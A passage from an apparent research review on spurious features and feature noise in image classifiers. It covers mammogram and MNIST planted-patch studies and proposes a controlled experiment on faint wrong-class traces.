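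Kang and colleagues applied the same procedure to mammograms, where a doctor can say more definitely which regions should matter. Networks trained on these images usually responded to breast tissue in the examples with low scores, but in those with high scores they gave weight to areas outside the breast, such as fat tissue on the chest. These are selected examples, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

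### The missing test of feature noise

The evidence about spurious features is much stronger than the evidence about feature noise. Researchers have changed backgrounds and planted cues in many ways, but the theorems about feature noise concern the more specific case of pictures that show the right class and also contain many faint patches of a wrong one.

One pattern used by Yang and colleagues comes close to a feature-noise patch. It resembles the digit 1, and they added it to MNIST images of the digit 0. The networks learned to treat it as a sign of 0, even though it overlaps with the core feature of another class. They could still recognise real 1s. Accuracy on unchanged test images never fell below 97.6%, and about a tenth of those images are 1s, so failing to recognise them would have lowered it much further.

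This pattern was both a wrong-class feature and a spurious cue, because it appeared only in images of 0 and so predicted their label. Yang and colleagues varied how many images contained it, but not how strong it was or how many patches it covered. The attached pictures in the experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues were not faint background traces either.

A direct test would blend patches from one class into the background of photographs of other classes and leave the labels unchanged. It would vary four things independently:

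1. the strength of each trace;
2. the number of patches that contain one;
3. whether the traces in a picture come from one wrong class or from many;
4. the share of training pictures with traces.

The wrong class should be chosen at random for each picture, so that faint cat features do not identify cars in particular. A network could still learn that faint cat features mean "not a cat", unless some cat pictures also had equally faint cat features in their backgrounds.

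The theories make different predictions about how the strength and number of traces affect a network. Traces of strength 0.01 in 200 patches and traces of strength 0.1 in 20 patches both add up to 2, so they should do equal harm to a linear classifier. The patch-wise network cubes each strength before adding, which gives 0.0002 for the first set and 0.02 for the second, a hundred times as much. If a trained network behaves like the patch-wise network, a few moderate traces should therefore do more harm than many faint ones with the same total.

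Interpreting the results would require a measure besides accuracy. At regular intervals during training, the experimenter could add a clear cat patch to a neutral picture and measure the change in the score for "cat". A small change would mean that the network had not learned the feature. A fall would mean that the network had learned it with the wrong sign, as Zou and colleagues predict for Adam with large batches. Repeating the test on networks trained with small batches would show whether small batches prevent this reversal in natural images, as they do in the simulation by Tang and colleagues.

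It would also help to know how much feature noise ordinary photographs contain, and the patch-by-patch measurements of Kang and colleagues could provide a first estimate. If removing a patch raises the probability of the correct class, the patch had a negative influence on that class. The other classes' scores would show which class the patch favoured, and therefore whether the traces in a photograph mostly favour the same wrong class, as the argument against linear classifiers requires. Their summary scores do not report these negative influences, because they use only the largest and the average influence.
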